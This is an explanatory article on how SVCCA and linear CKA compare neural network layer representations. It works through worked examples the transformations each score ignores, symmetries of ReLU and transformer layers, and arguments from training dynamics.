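# What SVCCA and linear CKA ignore when they compare neural network representations

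## Comparing two layers and deciding which differences to ignore

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measure how similar two neural network layers are. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron responds to an input with a number, its activation. Researchers compare layers to find out, for example, whether two trainings of the same design produce the same internal workings, or which layer of a deep network corresponds to a given layer of a shallower one. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed linear CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, partly because they thought methods like SVCCA ignored too much.

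SVCCA and linear CKA both reduce the comparison to a single number between 0 and 1, and both deliberately ignore some differences between layers. Because they don't ignore the same differences, two layers can look nearly identical by one score and quite different by the other. Interpreting either score requires knowing which differences it ignores.

### The activation matrix

Suppose we feed a network n inputs and record the responses of the p neurons in one layer in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. We then centre the table by subtracting each column's mean, so that each neuron's activations average zero. The centred table is the layer's activation matrix, X, and the layer's representation is this matrix for one fixed set of inputs.

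The example here is a layer with two neurons that receives four pictures: (a) a dog indoors, (b) a dog outdoors, (c) a cat indoors and (d) a cat outdoors. Neuron 1 has the activations 5, 5, −5, −5, so it separates dogs from cats. Neuron 2 has the activations 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which are a tenth as large and separate indoors from outdoors.

Each row of such a table describes an input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the dog indoors is at (5, 0.5). Each column describes a neuron as a list of its responses. Raghu and colleagues used the column view. They treated a neuron as the vector of its outputs over a dataset, and a layer as the space those vectors span, which is the set of all response patterns that can be made by adding multiples of the vectors.

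Either way, the choice of inputs comes first. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that a score ignores differences only after the table of activations has been built, so a careful choice of score cannot make up for a poor choice of inputs.

### Why the tables cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting one activation matrix from another is a poor way to compare them because their columns don't line up. The rows do, since both networks received the same inputs. But each column is a neuron, and Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that there is "no direct correspondence between the neurons".

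If the two neurons of the example layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) opens with this kind of swap. Yet the distance between X and its swapped copy (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 14.2, while X itself measures 10.05 on the same scale. Two tables of that size with nothing in common would also be 14.2 apart. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a plain feed-forward network has at least as many equivalent orderings as the product of the factorials of its hidden-layer widths, so one layer of 96 neurons already allows about 10¹⁵⁰.

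If order were the only problem, one could find the best-fitting ordering and then subtract. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to find such an ordering in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Each copy had a different seed, the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

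Later work on language models reached a similar conclusion. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models trained from five seeds on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized model had close counterparts in the others. Their test was stricter than the one from 2015. They took each neuron's best correlation, subtracted the best correlation it reached with a randomly rotated version of the other layer, and required the difference to exceed 0.5. The result depends heavily on this cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran the same test on five small models and found that 11.33% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Even at 0.4, the match was far from one-to-one, though all of these models are small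 by current standards.

The networks can still have much in common. Li and colleagues predicted each first-layer neuron of one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, and on average they needed fewer than five neurons for a fairly good prediction. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently. This evidence covers only the first two layers. Predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and they could not explain why. Raghu and colleagues found a clearer example in two small networks trained on a toy problem. The most active neurons looked unrelated, but suitable weighted sums of neurons from each network had almost indistinguishable response curves, up to a change of sign. A useful score must detect this agreement between weighted sums even when the individual neurons don't match.

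Another obstacle is that layers of different designs have different numbers of neurons. In the BERT family of language models, which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used for their experiments in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, the base model has 768 neurons per layer and the medium one has 512. A table with 512 columns can't be subtracted from one with 768. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes adding columns of zeros to the narrower table. This gives the tables the same width, but column 300 of one still has no particular relation to column 300 of the other.

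### Distances between inputs, and directions of variation

One way to avoid both obstacles is to first compare the inputs with each other within each network. The Gram matrix of a representation is the n by n table XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the rows of X. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so layers of 512 and 768 neurons give tables of the same shape. In the example, the dog indoors has a dot product of 24.75 with the dog outdoors and −24.75 with the cat indoors. The table also determines the distances between inputs. The two dogs are 1 apart, and the two indoor animals are 10 apart.

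The Gram matrix is also a sum with one term per neuron (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*). Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms, so the matrix does not change. The terms can be very unequal. Here neuron 1 contributes 25 or −25 to every entry, and neuron 2 contributes only 0.25 or −0.25.

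Principal components describe the same cloud of points by its directions. The first is the direction along which the inputs spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example they happen to coincide with the two neurons, and the first holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. If the cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron carries half of the variance, while the principal components still hold 99.01% and 0.99%. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, relies on the fact that a rotation can change the variances of single neurons but not those of the principal components.

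### The transformations a score may ignore

A score is invariant to a type of transformation if applying any transformation of that type to either representation never changes the score. In symbols, s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for every A and B of that type, where A and B can differ. So if Y is X after such a transformation, the score for X and Y equals the score for X and itself. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual families of transformations. The table applies one transformation from each family to the example layer, along with a rescaling of a single neuron. Angles are between two inputs, measured at the zero point.

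| Transformation | Example | Dog indoors moves from (5, 0.5) to | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of neurons | swap the two neurons | (0.5, 5) | distances and angles |
| Orthogonal | rotate by 45 degrees | (3.18, 3.89) | distances and angles |
| Invertible linear | add neuron 1 to neuron 2 | (5, 5.5) | in general neither |
| Isotropic scaling | double every activation | (10, 1) | angles, and ratios of distances |
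| Scaling of single neurons | multiply neuron 2 by 100 | (5, 50) | in general neither |
| Adding a constant | add 3 to neuron 1 | (8, 0.5) | distances |

The first three families are nested. Orthogonal transformations are the rotations and reflections, and they include every reordering. They replace X by XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix XQQᵀXᵀ is still XXᵀ. Invertible linear transformations replace X by XA, where A is any square matrix whose effect can be undone. They include all the orthogonal transformations and also allow stretching and shearing. Replacing both neurons by their sum is not invertible, because the two originals can't be recovered from the sum. A score that is invariant to the largest family is therefore also invariant to the smaller two.

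Isotropic scaling, which multiplies the whole layer by one positive number, is a modest addition to this list. Scaling single neurons is a larger one. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score which ignores both orthogonal transformations and the scale of single neurons ignores every invertible linear transformation. This follows from the singular value decomposition, by which any matrix can be written as an orthogonal transformation, then a separate scaling of each axis, then another orthogonal transformation. If none of these steps changes the score, their combination doesn't either. For example, adding neuron 1 to neuron 2 is equivalent to an orthogonal transformation, a scaling by 1.618 along one axis and 0.618 along the other, and a second orthogonal transformation.

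Centring the columns subtracts each column's mean, which removes any constant added to it. Klabunde and colleagues caution that this is also a decision. Centring the data means assuming that a shift of the whole cloud of points does not matter.

Canonical correlation analysis, the core step of SVCCA, ignores all invertible linear transformations, while linear CKA ignores only orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling.

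### Too strong and too weak

According to Klabunde and colleagues, a score should ignore exactly those transformations under which the representations count as equivalent, and the context determines which ones those are. A score's invariance is too strong if the score ignores a difference that matters for the question at hand, and too weak if the score is affected by a difference that doesn't matter. Ding and colleagues describe the same two requirements in terms of statistical testing. A measure needs sensitivity to changes that affect what a network does and specificity against changes that do not.

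Invariance to rotation is too strong for some purposes. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these representations destroys the fixed meanings that make them useful. Anyone searching for matching single neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did, has the same reason to avoid rotation invariance.

Karasan documents the opposite failure in a measurement made on one layer at a time. He took a common procedure for deciding how many principal components to keep, which compares their variances with those of shuffled data, and applied it to five language models before and after changing their internal axes. He adjusted the neighbouring weights so that the models' outputs stayed the same. In a control where the variances of the principal components did not change, the procedure still chose a different number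 of components in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, so that number is weak evidence of what the model computes.

Four small matrices are enough to produce both failures. Write the three ways of splitting the four pictures into pairs as

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

The first separates dogs from cats and the second indoors from outdoors. The third groups the dog indoors with the cat outdoors, against the other two. Each has length 1, each sums to zero, and all three are at right angles to one another. Let

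X = [10u₁, u₂], Y = [10u₁, u₃], Z = [10u₃, u₂], W = [10u₁, 100u₂].

X is the layer used so far. The table gives the position of each input in all four.

| Input | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) dog indoors | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) | (5, 50) |
| (b) dog outdoors | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) | (−5, −0.5) | (5, −50) |
| (c) cat indoors | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, 50) |
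| (d) cat outdoors | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) | (5, −0.5) | (−5, −50) |

W is X with neuron 2 multiplied by 100. A following layer could get the same information from both by giving neuron 2 a hundredth of the weight in W, so a score under which X and W differ is not invariant enough for comparing the information available to that layer. But the scaling changes which pictures are close together. In X, the nearest neighbour of the indoor dog is the other dog, at distance 1. In W, it is the indoor cat, at distance 10, and the other dog is 100 away. If we want to compare which pictures are similar in each layer, a score under which X and W are identical is too invariant because it ignores this change.

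Y and Z each share one of X's two directions. Y has the large one, which separates dogs from cats, and Z has only the faint one. Any score that ignores invertible linear transformations must be the same for Y and Z when each is compared with X, although most people would say that Y is much closer. Such a score ignores the factors of 10, so comparing X with Y becomes comparing [u₁, u₂] with [u₁, u₃], and comparing X with Z becomes comparing [u₁, u₂] with [u₃, u₂]. Swapping pictures (b) and (c) in every table swaps u₁ and u₂ and leaves u₃ unchanged. This turns the first comparison into the second, apart from the order of the neurons, so the two results must be equal unless the score depends on the order in which the pictures are listed.

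Kornblith and colleagues consider this a defect. They argue that the large principal components are similar across seeds and largely determine the distances between inputs, which have proved useful in practice. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead studies how far a network's outputs determine its internal representations. It treats invariance to linear transformations as the most natural choice for that purpose, but does not recommend it in general.

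## Which changes to a layer leave the network's behaviour the same

The usual argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations is that the rest of the network can compensate for them. Kornblith and colleagues explained this argument, which they credited to Raghu and colleagues, but rejected its conclusion.

### Undoing the change in the next layer

Suppose the next layer has a table of weights V, with one row for each neuron of the current layer. It multiplies the activation matrix X by V, adds a constant to each column and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. If we replace X with XA, where A is invertible, and V with A⁻¹V, then

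(XA)(A⁻¹V) = XV.

The next layer and every layer after it compute the same numbers as before. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and 3 on the example layer X would need weights 1 and 0.03 on W, and both pairs of weights give 6.5 for the dog indoors.

Getting from this algebra to a rule for similarity scores takes three premises:

1. The rest of the network uses the layer's activations only through the product XV.
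2. For every invertible A, some choice of next-layer weights gets the same product from XA.
3. If the next layer can get the same product from two representations, they should count as equivalent.

Together, the three premises imply that a score should ignore every invertible linear transformation. The algebra proves the premise about the weights, but the other two can be disputed.

Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's activations directly to those of a later layer. In these networks, changing V alone doesn't restore the output, because the activations also reach the later layer through the skip connection. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that restoring it requires applying the same transformation to all the layers that skip connections join. They found no equivalent rule for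 layers that a skip connection bypasses.

A different weakness of the premise about equivalence is that it concerns only what the next layer can do with XA, not whether the current layer could produce XA. In a network without nonlinear functions, it always could. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity between them. Multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This leaves so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without increasing the network's error.

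### What a ReLU layer can produce

Most layers apply a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For several such functions, Godfrey and colleagues worked out which invertible transformations applied before the function have an equivalent invertible transformation after it. For ReLU, these transformations reorder neurons, multiply individual neurons by positive numbers, or do both. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, they can only reorder neurons.

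A layer with two ReLU neurons and three inputs shows the difference between rescaling and rotating. The last two columns give the activations after ReLU when we change the layer's incoming weights. The change in the first of these columns multiplies neuron 2 by 10, and the change in the second rotates the space by a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a).

| Input | Before ReLU | After ReLU | After ReLU, neuron 2 times 10 | After ReLU, quarter turn |
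|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 20) | (0, 1) |
| (ii) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 50) | (0, 1) |
| (iii) | (−4, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 20) | (0, 0) |

If the next layer has one neuron that adds the two activations, its outputs are 3, 6 and 2. After the rescaling, the neuron gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 0.1. After the quarter turn, inputs (i) and (ii) have identical activations, so no next-layer weights can give them different outputs.

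We could instead rotate the activations after ReLU, which would move input (i) from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). The next layer could undo this rotation, but a ReLU neuron never has an activation of −2, so no network of this design has such a representation. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes the same obstacle in the feed-forward layers of language models, where the next weights can undo a rotation of the hidden activations but the rotation cannot be fully absorbed into weights.

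A ReLU neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. A weighted sum of the original two neurons' outputs can therefore bend only along the two lines where one of those neurons' inputs crosses zero. A neuron that mixes their inputs before the ReLU bends along some other line, so no weighted sum of the original outputs can reproduce it.

Godfrey and colleagues tested changes to a layer in a five-layer image classifier that was about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLU units, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering and rescaling did.

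Even so, two networks of the same design trained from different seeds can differ by more than the order and scale of their neurons. In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from a different seed. The original networks had an accuracy of 91.3%. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than about 10% in accuracy at most layers. An unrestricted linear connection did significantly better. So a linear map can capture similarities between networks from different seeds that an exact ReLU symmetry can't. I think this is a better reason for ignoring invertible transformations of ReLU layers than the weight-absorption argument, though it is a practical reason and depends on the networks.

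The two kinds of match differ less if we look at more than one layer. Suppose that, at each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a constant shift turns one ReLU network's values before ReLU exactly into another's, without merging any two points. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that every neuron the task uses in the earlier layer then has a single partner in the other network, up to rescaling. A neuron counts as used if its value before ReLU is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and at least one of its outgoing weights is not zero. The networks Li and colleagues compared in 2015 had many neurons without close partners, so either they lacked such an exact match or their task left many neurons unused.

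Reordering and rescaling neurons are not the only ways to change a ReLU network without changing its function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) looks for conditions under which the function determines the weights up to these two operations. But *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of layers, so no operation on a single layer can turn one into the other. Braun and colleagues used a simpler change, adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The outputs stay the same, but X gains columns that are generally not linear combinations of the old ones, so even a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation can change.

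### Rotations in transformers

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, rotations of the residual stream are exact symmetries. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and it carries information between the network's blocks. Each block takes in the stream through a table of input weights and adds its result back through a table of output weights. Between blocks, RMS normalisation divides the list by its overall size.

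Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that we can rotate this stream by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the network's output. The proof follows the stream through the network:

- Multiplying the table of initial word representations by Q makes the stream start as XQ.
- Rotation preserves length, so normalising XQ gives the normalised X, rotated by Q.
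- Multiplying each block's input weights by Qᵀ on the left undoes the rotation before the block does anything nonlinear.
- Multiplying its output weights by Q on the right rotates the result, which then adds correctly to the rotated stream.
- Multiplying the final output weights by Qᵀ undoes the rotation for the last time.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the stream onto its principal components and deleted the smallest. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, a language model from 2023, while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. The loss came from the deletion, since the rotation alone leaves the network's output unchanged.

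Stretching the residual stream by different amounts in different directions changes the network's behaviour because of the normalisation step. For example, suppose two inputs produce the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5. If we multiply the second neuron by 10, the lengths become 40.1 and 30.3, so normalisation shrinks the first more than the second. This difference depends on the input, so no fixed weights can correct it for all inputs. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number is harmless, because normalisation divides it out again (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). The residual stream therefore has almost exactly the symmetries that linear CKA ignores. However, Q must be the same in every block of the network, while a score that compares one pair of layers at a time allows a different rotation for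 each pair.

Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average over all neurons from each input's activations. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, in which all neurons are equally active, so arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the network's behaviour. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the preceding output weights and LayerNorm's learned scales into the following input weights. The converted network computes the same outputs using RMS normalisation, and any rotation then preserves them exactly.

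The attention part of a transformer has larger symmetries. Each of its several heads computes values, which carry information between positions in the text. The head averages these values over positions and multiplies the result by output weights, with no nonlinear step in between. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible change to the values within one head leaves the network's output exactly the same if the output weights undo it. The weight-absorption argument therefore holds fully within a single head.

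Each head also computes queries and keys, whose dot products determine how much each position contributes to the average. An invertible change to the queries leaves the head's output unchanged if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. Fewer such changes are possible in the many recent models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the only changes that still leave the output the same are a rotation and a scaling within each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in the change from 16,384 to 128.

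Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combined several of these symmetries to align independently trained models. They fitted one rotation for the residual stream, a reordering for each feed-forward layer and a looser kind of reordering for the attention heads. They could then average the weights of two image transformers, or of two GPT-2 language models, with little or no increase in error. Earlier attempts that only reordered neurons had often failed. Much of the apparent difference between these models therefore came from the choice of axes.

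### The argument from training

Kornblith and colleagues had a separate reason for ignoring rotations but not stretches, which concerns how networks learn. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose we hold X fixed and train the next layer's weights V. Let G be the table of derivatives of the error with respect to the entries of XV, and let η be the step size. One step replaces V with V − ηXᵀG, so that

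XV becomes XV − ηXXᵀG.

The update to XV depends on X only through the Gram matrix XXᵀ and the current value of XV, and rotating X leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. The starting value of XV also has to match. If we draw the initial weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normals with mean zero and equal variance, then QV is exactly as likely as V. Training on rotated activations therefore follows the same possible courses, with the same probabilities, as training on the original ones. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, proved a version of this for a network's inputs. If the first layer is fully connected and starts from such a distribution, everything the later layers learn depends on the training inputs only through their labels and Gram matrix.

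A stretch changes the Gram matrix. With squared error and very small steps, the error along each principal component shrinks at a rate proportional to that component's variance. The next layer, if trained on X, therefore learns to tell dogs from cats 100 times as fast as indoors from outdoors. If trained on W, it learns to tell indoors from outdoors faster. The layers trained on X and W reach the same outputs on these pictures if training runs to the end, but not if it stops early.

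Wadia and colleagues showed that a linear transformation of a network's inputs can greatly change how well it generalises. They trained networks on whitened images, which are linearly transformed so that all the principal components have equal variance. The first layer could have undone the transformation by changing its weights. Yet when they whitened training and test images together and had fewer images than input dimensions, fully connected networks did no better than chance on the test images. On CIFAR-10, a 20% performance gap between networks trained on whitened and unwhitened images remained even at the largest dataset size.

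The argument also relies on networks trained from different seeds having similar large principal components. To show this, Kornblith and colleagues took the same intermediate layer from two such networks and coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the first two principal components in one network. When they plotted the images by their positions on the other network's first two components, the colours still formed an orderly pattern.

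### Whether facts about training can settle the choice

However, the conclusion of this argument depends on the training method. For a linear layer with squared error, Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error, replaces XXᵀ in the update above with X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. This expression stays the same if we replace X with XA, for any invertible matrix A. Wadia and colleagues proved that training with Newton's method in this case is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened data. By the reasoning of Kornblith and colleagues, a score for layers trained this way should ignore every invertible linear transformation.

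Adam, a very widely used training method, takes steps that depend on the choice of axes, because it divides the step for each weight by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients were. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that ordinary gradient descent commutes with rotations of the weights, while Adam commutes only with reorderings. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) concludes that two transformers that differ by a rotation of the residual stream produce the same outputs at every training step under gradient descent, but not under Adam.

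Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested whether rotating the queries and keys in attention heads affects training. Each pair of small transformers computed exactly the same function at the start but had differently rotated queries and keys, and both trained on the same data in the same order. For comparison, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. After one step of Adam, the rotated pairs differed by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pairs. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights, which don't depend on the rotation, were 56% apart. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs drifted no further apart than the perturbed ones.

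Another difficulty is that this argument applies only if training continues from the transformed layer. If two finished networks have representations X and XA, and the next layer's weights compensate for A, they give the same output for every input, however they were produced. The stretch matters to someone who plans to train the networks further, because it affects which distinctions the next layer learns first, but not to someone who only wants to know what the finished networks compute.

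Training could still favour some of the equivalent networks over others. Consider a linear neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, whose product has to be 4. The pairs (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0.1, 40) all work, but the sums of their squares are 8, 17 and about 1,600. If training favours small weights, it fixes the neuron's scale and leaves only its sign open, since (−2, −2) has the same sum of squares as (2, 2). Braun and colleagues proved more generally that, in their linear networks, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same hidden representation up to an orthogonal transformation, so their Gram matrix depends only on the training data. Theiss and colleagues extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Under some conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a function within a family of symmetries have the same Gram matrix, even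 if their widths differ.

I think this is the best version of the training argument because it applies to finished networks, though it assumes that both have settled on small weights. If they have, a rotation between them is arbitrary, while a stretch suggests that they solve different problems or solve the same problem differently. Braun and colleagues did not assume any particular learning method, and they mention only that a preference for small weights would be compatible with what others have found about gradient descent. They also showed that resistance to noise in the weights is enough to determine the representation, but neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs is. When they rescaled neurons in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, the outputs did not change, but accuracy then fell faster when they added noise to the weights. The original and rescaled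 networks therefore behave the same only if nothing disturbs their weights.

So facts about training can explain why distances between inputs often recur across seeds, and they can justify paying attention to those distances in a particular comparison. But they don't single out one invariance for all finished networks, and neither does architecture, as the table shows. The table includes two functions not discussed above. Theus and colleagues list GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as allowing only reorderings, and Theiss and colleagues note that tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, also allows sign flips. In the table, "too broad" means that a family includes transformations that are not exact symmetries of the layer, and "too narrow" means that it leaves out some that are.

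| Layer | Exact linear symmetries | All orthogonal transformations | All invertible linear transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | every invertible transformation | too narrow | fits |
| GELU layer | reordering | too broad | too broad |
| tanh layer | reordering and sign flips | too broad | too broad |
| ReLU layer | reordering and positive rescaling of single neurons | too broad in including rotations, too narrow in leaving out rescaling | too broad |
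| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | one orthogonal transformation shared by all blocks, and isotropic scaling | fits, apart from the scaling | too broad |
| Values in one attention head | every invertible transformation | too narrow | fits |
| Queries and keys in one head, no rotary encoding | every invertible transformation of the queries, with the matching inverse for the keys | too narrow | fits |
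| Queries and keys in one head, rotary encoding | rotation and scaling within each pair of coordinates | too broad in mixing pairs, too narrow in leaving out scaling | too broad |

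## Canonical correlation, and what SVCCA changes by discarding small directions

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the core step of SVCCA, in a 1936 paper. Researchers had used it to compare models with measured brain activity and to align word representations across languages before Raghu and colleagues applied it to the layers of deep networks.

### Matching directions in two layers

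CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA chooses each later pair of sums the same way, but each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. The process stops when the narrower layer has no directions left, so layers of 512 and 768 neurons have 512 canonical correlations.

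Kornblith and colleagues describe a standard way to compute all of them at once:

1. Replace the columns of X with an orthonormal basis Q_X. Its columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the columns of X.
2. Do the same for Y to get Q_Y.
3. Compute Q_XᵀQ_Y, whose entries are the cosines of the angles between the columns of Q_X and those of Q_Y.
4. Take the singular values of this table. They are the canonical correlations, from largest to smallest.

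This works because any weighted sum of X's neurons, scaled to length 1, equals Q_Xa for some unit vector a. A sum from the other layer is likewise Q_Yb. Both sums are centred and have length 1, so their correlation is their dot product, aᵀQ_XᵀQ_Yb. Its maximum is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Repeating the maximisation with each new a and b orthogonal to the earlier ones gives the remaining singular values in descending order.

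For the example layer X = [10u₁, u₂], the basis is [u₁, u₂]. Suppose we compare X with a layer D = [10u₁, u₂ + u₃]. The second neuron of D has the activations 1, −1, 0, 0, so it separates indoors from outdoors for dogs but does not respond to cats. The basis for D is u₁ and (u₂ + u₃)/√2, and Q_XᵀQ_D has 1 and 0.71 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 for the direction that separates dogs from cats and 0.71 for the best remaining pair of directions.

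Two common scores summarize these correlations. Their mean, which Raghu and colleagues used, is 0.85 here. The mean of their squares is 0.75. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean of the squares is the share of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on the other layer can predict. D predicts all of the variance in u₁ and half of the variance in u₂, which averages to 0.75.

The canonical correlations of X are 1 and 0 with Y, 1 and 0 with Z, and 1 and 1 with W. Both summaries therefore give 0.5 for Y, 0.5 for Z and 1 for W, so Y and Z tie, as expected.

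### Why CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation

The proof uses only the space that the columns span. Each column of XA is a weighted sum of the columns of X. Because A is invertible, X equals (XA)A⁻¹, so each column of X is also a weighted sum of the columns of XA. The columns of X and XA therefore span the same space.

If X has independent columns, an orthonormal basis of that space computed from XA may differ from Q_X, but only by an orthogonal matrix. To see this, write the new basis as Q_XB. Its columns are orthonormal, so

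I = (Q_XB)ᵀ(Q_XB) = BᵀQ_XᵀQ_XB = BᵀB.

The table in step 3 becomes BᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y, which has the same singular values as Q_XᵀQ_Y because B is orthogonal. The same argument applies to Y. So the canonical correlations describe the angles between the two spaces and do not depend on how much variance lies along each direction.

### Layers with as many neurons as inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes a score useless when a layer is wide enough. Their Theorem 1 applies to any score s, including CCA, that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of its first argument. If X and Y are both n by p tables of rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. Rank n means that the n rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs.

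The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y. Add p − n rows to X that are independent of one another and at right angles to all of its existing rows. This gives a square, invertible table X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since s ignores A,

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

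Each column of a centred table sums to zero, so the table's rank is at most n − 1. Two centred tables of rank n − 1 both span the space of all columns that sum to zero, so the conclusion still holds with n − 1 in place of n.

Centred activations on the example's four pictures lie in a three-dimensional space, so three independent neurons span it. If X gains a third neuron with activations 0.001u₃, and Y gains one with activations 0.001u₂, both layers span the whole space. Their CCA score then rises from 0.5 to 1, even though the added neurons are ten thousand times weaker than the strongest one.

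Real layers can reach this limit. A convolutional layer with 96 channels has 98,304 neurons when it processes the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10, whose training set contains only 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a score could require more examples than were used to train the network. More inputs can solve the problem where they are available. Language models, for example, have thousands of neurons in a layer, but they can be run on millions of tokens of text. The inputs must far outnumber the neurons, because chance correlations raise CCA scores well before the limit.

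Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, found a related problem when comparing the weight matrices of language models instead of their activations. CCA gives the same score to any two square orthogonal matrices of the same size, however different their entries are. Linear CKA does too, but for a different reason. QQᵀ is the identity for every such matrix Q, so their Gram matrices are equal.

### Why SVCCA discards small directions

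SVCCA reduces each layer to its leading principal components before applying CCA. It usually keeps the fewest components that together explain 99% of that layer's variance. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers. If one layer keeps 40 components and the other 60, there are 40 correlations to average.

Raghu and colleagues argued that many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. They illustrated the problem this causes for CCA with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, of which 50 align perfectly with A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures everything useful in B and only part of what is useful in C. Applying the singular value decomposition before CCA shows how many directions each layer needs.

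The difference appears in the number of directions kept, not in the SVCCA score. A has only 50 dimensions, so each comparison has 50 correlations, all equal to 1, and their mean is 1 with or without truncation.

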